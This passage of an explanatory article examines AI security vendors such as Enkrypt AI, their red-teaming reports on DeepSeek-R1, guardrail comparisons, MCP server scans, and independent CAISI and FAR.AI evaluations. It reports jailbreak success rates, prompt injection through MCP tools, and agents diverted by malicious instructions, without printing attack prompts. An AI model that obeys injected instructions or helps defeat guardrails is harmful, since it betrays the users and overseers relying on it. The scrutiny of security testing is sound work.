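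Under Article 26, also on the Commission's site, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. The deployer must also tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law. According to VDE, a German engineering association, banks that use AI to check creditworthiness must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

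The bank's chatbot is not high-risk while it only explains fees. If the bank starts using it to judge who is creditworthy, it becomes high-risk, and the bank may take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. Mills warns that companies take on the provider's duties when they repurpose someone else's system for a high-risk use. Many of Agarwal's customers build their own applications on a general model and might assume that its maker carries the legal burden.

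### Can software check compliance?

In June 2025, Enkrypt AI released software that automatically checks AI output against laws and standards, including the EU AI Act, a voluntary US framework for managing AI risk, and US laws on health privacy and equal access to credit (Enkrypt AI, 2025). In the announcement, Agarwal said that "trust requires explainability" and that the software could explain why an output might break a policy. That would help a compliance officer reviewing a flagged message. But a rejected loan applicant needs to know why the bank's model rejected her, and a separate program can't determine that from the rejection letter.

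The company also promised that every output would be "compliant by design". Software can reliably check some things, such as whether the bank has kept its logs or whether an answer contains an account number. Discrimination is harder to detect because it usually shows only across many decisions. A thousand rejection letters can each be polite and plausible even if most go to one ethnic group, and a filter that checks them one at a time would pass them all.

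Vendors also had little official material to check systems against in 2025. Under the Act, the authorities presume that a system complies if it follows harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU has formally adopted. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records only one such standard, on quality management, published that month. An automated check therefore reflects the vendor's own reading of the law.

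That reading has not always been reliable. Enkrypt AI's *The Clock is Ticking* (2025) wrongly told customers that the EU had prohibited high-risk systems in February 2025. The EU had banned a short list of practices, such as social scoring, and high-risk systems remained legal, as the company's earlier guide had correctly explained. Both pages advertise a cut of up to 90% in manual compliance work, but neither gives a measurement to support it.

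The DeepSeek report's warning about the EU AI Act and US lending and housing law has a related weakness, because these laws mostly govern what a company does with a model. A recipe app and a tenant-screening service could both run on R1, with its 83% bias score, but only the screening service would be making decisions about housing. Even if the model scored well, the service might still treat applicants unfairly because of their postcodes or the landlord's instructions.

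To find out, the bank or the landlord would have to compare actual decisions across groups, which often requires sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity. The EU's 2026 amendment makes this easier by allowing deployers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act had previously given this permission only to providers of high-risk systems.

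## Does selling the remedy distort the findings?

Enkrypt AI earned its money from tests and guardrails, and companies buy more of both when models look dangerous. Agarwal therefore had a reason to publish alarming results, and he could have done so without inventing any. A vendor that tests 20 models for five kinds of harm and compares each model with three others has 300 ratios to choose from. If it puts the most frightening one in a headline, readers will overestimate how dangerous the typical model is, even though the ratio is accurate.

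A vendor could distort its findings without fabricating anything, by choosing which real results to publish. Repeating a test would probably expose a made-up number, but it would confirm a real number that the vendor picked because it was frightening. Readers could detect that selection only by seeing the results the vendor left out.

Ordinary cybersecurity has a similar problem. Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay studied public threat reports by security companies and independent research centres in *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2021). The companies concentrated on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims and neglected attacks on civil society groups, which can't afford expensive protection. The researchers concluded that commercial interests skew the overall picture, which can happen even if every report is accurate.

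Sander Schulhoff, a researcher who runs competitions in attacking language models, has made the harshest criticism of companies like Enkrypt AI, though he names neither the company nor Agarwal.

### From finding to sale

Enkrypt AI ended its DeepSeek report by recommending data for safety training, continuous red teaming, guardrails and monitoring, all of which it sold. It also used a product name, Sentry Red Teaming, to describe its tests. This overlap is weak evidence of distortion, since an honest company would also build products for the problems it had found.

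The company's wording is better evidence of distortion. It rated R1's toxicity "HIGH" although only 6.68% of the toxicity attacks worked, and its summary gives no threshold for "high". It also rated R1 "Highly Vulnerable" on environmental impact, which none of its five sets of tests measured. Both labels and the choice of comparison models in the headline make R1 look worse than the data do. But the company marked false statements, data privacy and information integrity as "Not Tested", when it could have left those rows out.

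Agarwal told Fund/Build/Scale, "Don't pitch a technology, pitch a story." He was advising founders on how to raise money for a very young company, and by "story" he meant the problems they solve and how they differ from others. His advice is not evidence of how he reports test results.

### Testing other companies' guardrails

The conflict of interest is plainer in Enkrypt AI's *When Guardrails Bend*, a July 2025 report on guardrails from three much larger companies. The testers tried 2,160 attacks against Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Prompt Shield, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, and Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard. Enkrypt AI (2025) announced in its press release that the Azure and Meta systems had let through more than half of the attacks. It also named Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in the headline, but the release gave no rate for it.

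The number of attacks seems adequate. If the testers divided them equally among the three companies, each faced 720, and the margin of error for a rate near 50% would be only about 4 percentage points either way. The products' settings may matter more. Enkrypt AI called the "default protections" too basic and offered guidance on "advanced configuration", so a customer who adjusted the same products might get better results. The public summary leaves out how many harmless messages each guardrail blocked.

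Enkrypt AI did not include its own guardrails among the products it listed. "Enterprise leaders can't assume AI guardrails will hold," Agarwal said in the release, and that warning applies to his product too. Leaving it out avoided a self-serving ranking, but readers learned only about the weaknesses of the alternatives.

Enkrypt AI has published such rankings separately, and its *AI Research* page links to three comparisons of its guardrails with other companies' products, including Azure's and Amazon's. A buyer should be wary of any ranking like this, because a vendor that chooses the attacks can easily choose ones that its product already recognises, even without meaning to. In the *Agent Security Benchmark*, another seller, GuardionAI, gave its own guardrail 86% for detecting attacks, Azure's 43% and Amazon's 11%.

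However, some of Enkrypt AI's research weakens the case for buying the guardrails it sells. The same page lists a paper in which the company found that stronger guardrails can make a system less useful.

### Counting flaws in MCP servers

Enkrypt AI's counts of vulnerabilities in MCP servers, the programs that give agents their tools and data, vary widely.

| Published | Servers scanned | Vulnerabilities | Per server | Servers affected |
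|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,000 | about 5,200 | 5.2 | 32% (critical flaws only) |
| August 2026 | 25,000 | 143,000 | 5.7 | 73% |
| Product page after the sale | 64,000 | 103,000 | 1.6 | 48% |

The August figures come from Anaconda's announcement that it had bought the company, and cover "the past two months". The last row comes from Anaconda's *Ship Safer AI Faster*, a page that advertises the scanner and guardrails and gives no time period for the data. Neither source defines "vulnerability".

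A larger share of clean servers explains only part of the drop from 5.7 to 1.6 flaws per server. Among servers with at least one flaw, the average also fell, from 7.8 to 3.4. The bigger scan can't be the smaller one plus 39,000 more servers, because the total number of flaws would then be at least 143,000. The scans may have covered largely different servers, developers may have fixed many flaws in between, or Enkrypt AI may have changed how it counted flaws, for example by discarding false alarms. Anaconda doesn't explain the difference, but it put the less alarming figures on a page meant to sell the product, which is the opposite of what we would expect if selling the remedy distorted the findings.

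Enkrypt AI's October post, *We Scanned 1,000 MCP Servers. ~33% Had Critical Vulnerabilities* (2025), gives the best idea of what the scanner counts. Some of the findings are clearly serious. In one popular server, the company found 13 places where an attacker could insert their own commands and potentially take over the machine.

How dangerous other items are depends on how people use the server. Enkrypt AI counted "prompt injection possibilities" in 35% of servers, meaning that a tool passes on outside text that could contain hostile instructions. Any tool that reads emails or web pages does this. The most common finding, in 41% of servers, was a failure to check who may do what. That is dangerous on a server that a whole company shares, but one that a developer runs on her own laptop may have no other users to keep out.

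The company again claimed more than its data supported. It scanned "the top 1,000" servers but wrote that one in three servers "in production" had critical flaws. It used the post to launch its scanner, for which it claimed "0 false positives in critical findings" without saying who had checked them.

Enkrypt AI also wrote that its findings matched "broader research", which put the chance of a successful attack at 92% for a company using about ten MCP plugins. This support was less independent than it sounded, because the figure came from Pynt, another security vendor, through a VentureBeat article that also quoted Enkrypt AI's chief security officer.

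The number of vulnerabilities a scanner reports can fall sharply when someone checks them. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser, working for the security company Trend Micro, used an AI agent to search more than 19,000 public collections of MCP server code. The agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities on its first pass, and the researchers concluded that only 4.1% of these were exploitable. Enkrypt AI's scanner may be much more accurate. But if the same share applied to its 143,000 findings, fewer than 6,000 would be exploitable, which would still be a serious problem but a much smaller one than the announcement implied.

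Trend Micro sells security too, so its low figure is also a reminder that vendors sometimes publish results that make their market look smaller.

### A critic with something to sell

Schulhoff set out his criticism in December 2025, in the Lenny's Podcast interview *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*. He described a typical sale. A company's head of security is worried about AI and calls in a vendor. The vendor runs automated red teaming and gets the company's model to produce hate speech or weapons advice. The shocked customer asks what to do, and the vendor offers a guardrail. Schulhoff calls this example "somewhat speculative" in his essay *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, but Agarwal presents testing and protection in a similar order.

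Schulhoff thinks customers learn nothing specific about their own models from automated red teaming, because it finds failures in every current model. He also thinks the guardrails sold as the remedy hardly work against determined people, who in his research beat every defence within roughly 10 to 30 attempts.

His first point is right about whether models fail but not about how often. Even if every model fails at least once, some fail far more often than others, so a success rate from a fair test can help a company choose between them in a way that a single failure can't.

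He also argues that a claim to stop 99% of attacks can't be statistically meaningful, because the number of possible prompts is one followed by a million zeros. This is a mistake, because a pollster can estimate the views of a huge country from a thousand people if she picks them at random. A much stronger objection, which Schulhoff also makes, is that attackers search for the prompts that work, and a fixed list of old attacks can't imitate that search.

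His most serious accusation is that vendors make up numbers. He told the podcast that people at these companies had described "fabricating statistics" to him. The essay, which also draws on conversations with people in the industry, makes the milder charge of "poor/misleading evaluations" and too much reliance on tests in English. The fabrication accusation is second-hand and he names no company, so it isn't evidence against Enkrypt AI.

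He was more generous about motives. He first said he didn't think there was malice in the industry, then corrected himself, saying "maybe there's a little malice". He blamed the sale of ineffective guardrails mainly on people not understanding how AI differs from ordinary software. If he is right, many vendors believe their own findings. That makes them less blameworthy, but it doesn't make the findings more reliable. Sincere vendors may check a frightening result less carefully because it fits what they expected.

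Schulhoff, Agarwal's harshest critic, also has a financial interest in his own advice. He advises companies to hire or train an expert in AI security, and in the same essay he advertises his courses, private red teaming and advisory work. If we dismissed Agarwal because he profits from his advice, we would have to dismiss Schulhoff too. Schulhoff also calls monitoring and compliance tools very useful, and these are among the products Enkrypt AI sells.

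### Measurements by others

Someone who wants a particular result may still measure it correctly, so the best check is whether people with other interests find the same thing. At first, most of the findings available to buyers of DeepSeek-R1 came from vendors. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco, which also sells security products, and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 jailbreak prompts on R1, and all of them worked. They published on the same day as Enkrypt AI, which reported a lower rate of 45% for harmful content.

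The US government published its own evaluation eight months later. It came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST and sells no guardrails. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, an updated R1, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

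The jailbreak rates differ by a factor of almost 12, close to Enkrypt AI's 11. The match is partly luck, because CAISI used other prompts and newer models, but it supports the broader finding that DeepSeek's safety training was much easier to defeat than that of leading American models. A company deciding whether to use R1 in the eight months before CAISI published would have been better off heeding the vendors than ignoring them because of their motives.

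CAISI had a different conflict of interest. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a congressman who hoped the evaluation would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices.

The developer Eric Hartford called the evaluation a "hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objected that CAISI had used private tests that nobody else could repeat and had not compared DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama and Mistral. The complaint about private tests is fair. The one about open models is only partly right, since CAISI did compare DeepSeek with OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are public. Hartford also has a stake, because he makes uncensored models. Yet he agrees that DeepSeek is easier to jailbreak,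 and he advises companies to test any model they use and put a guardrail around it, much as Agarwal does.

Later test results are more mixed. In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that covered ability and cost but not security. It found the model cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven tests, which did little to support Lutnick's message. CAISI had also committed to its set of tests in advance, which prevents an evaluator from choosing tests by their results.

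That month, researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit institute, filled the gap on security with figures as alarming as any vendor's. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that V4 Pro refused every harmful request when they asked directly, but that 98–100% of their attacks succeeded.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, did cover the security of a model from another Chinese company. None of the publicly available attacks hijacked agents running on GLM-5.2, and the model refused most malicious requests about hacking even when the testers used jailbreaks. But it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, and it never refused to help develop working exploits for software flaws.

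CAISI disclosed much more about this assessment than Enkrypt AI did about R1. It reported that it used 30 malicious hacking requests, chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model, and had AI models grade the answers. It also disclosed that the American models ran with their makers' additional safeguards switched on, while the Chinese models ran without any, as they would if a company hosted them itself. Readers can therefore take into account that the gap between the American and Chinese models reflects those safeguards as well as training.

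### What a buyer should ask for

Anaconda offers buyers a nine-point checklist for comparing red-teaming vendors. A company that would rather not take its checklist from a vendor could start with these requests:

- **The prompts.** A vendor may have good reason not to publish them, since developers could train their models to pass the test, but it can show them to a customer in confidence.
- **The sample size**, including how many times the testers tried each request.
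- **The judging method**, with a random sample of answers that counted as failures. For a vulnerability scan, the buyer needs the definition of a vulnerability and the share of findings that someone confirmed.
- **Results for every comparison model in every area**, and whether the vendor chose them before it saw the results. If the vendor is selling a guardrail, its own product should face the same attacks as its rivals'.

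The buyer should also get a test from someone who does not sell the fix. This takes longer, because an outside tester has to learn the system first, while a vendor that both tests and sells the fix can turn a failure into a new filter within hours. The tester's fee should not depend on how many problems turn up, since that would create another conflict of interest. A company that can't afford two suppliers can have its own staff resend 50 of the vendor's prompts, chosen at random, and read the answers.
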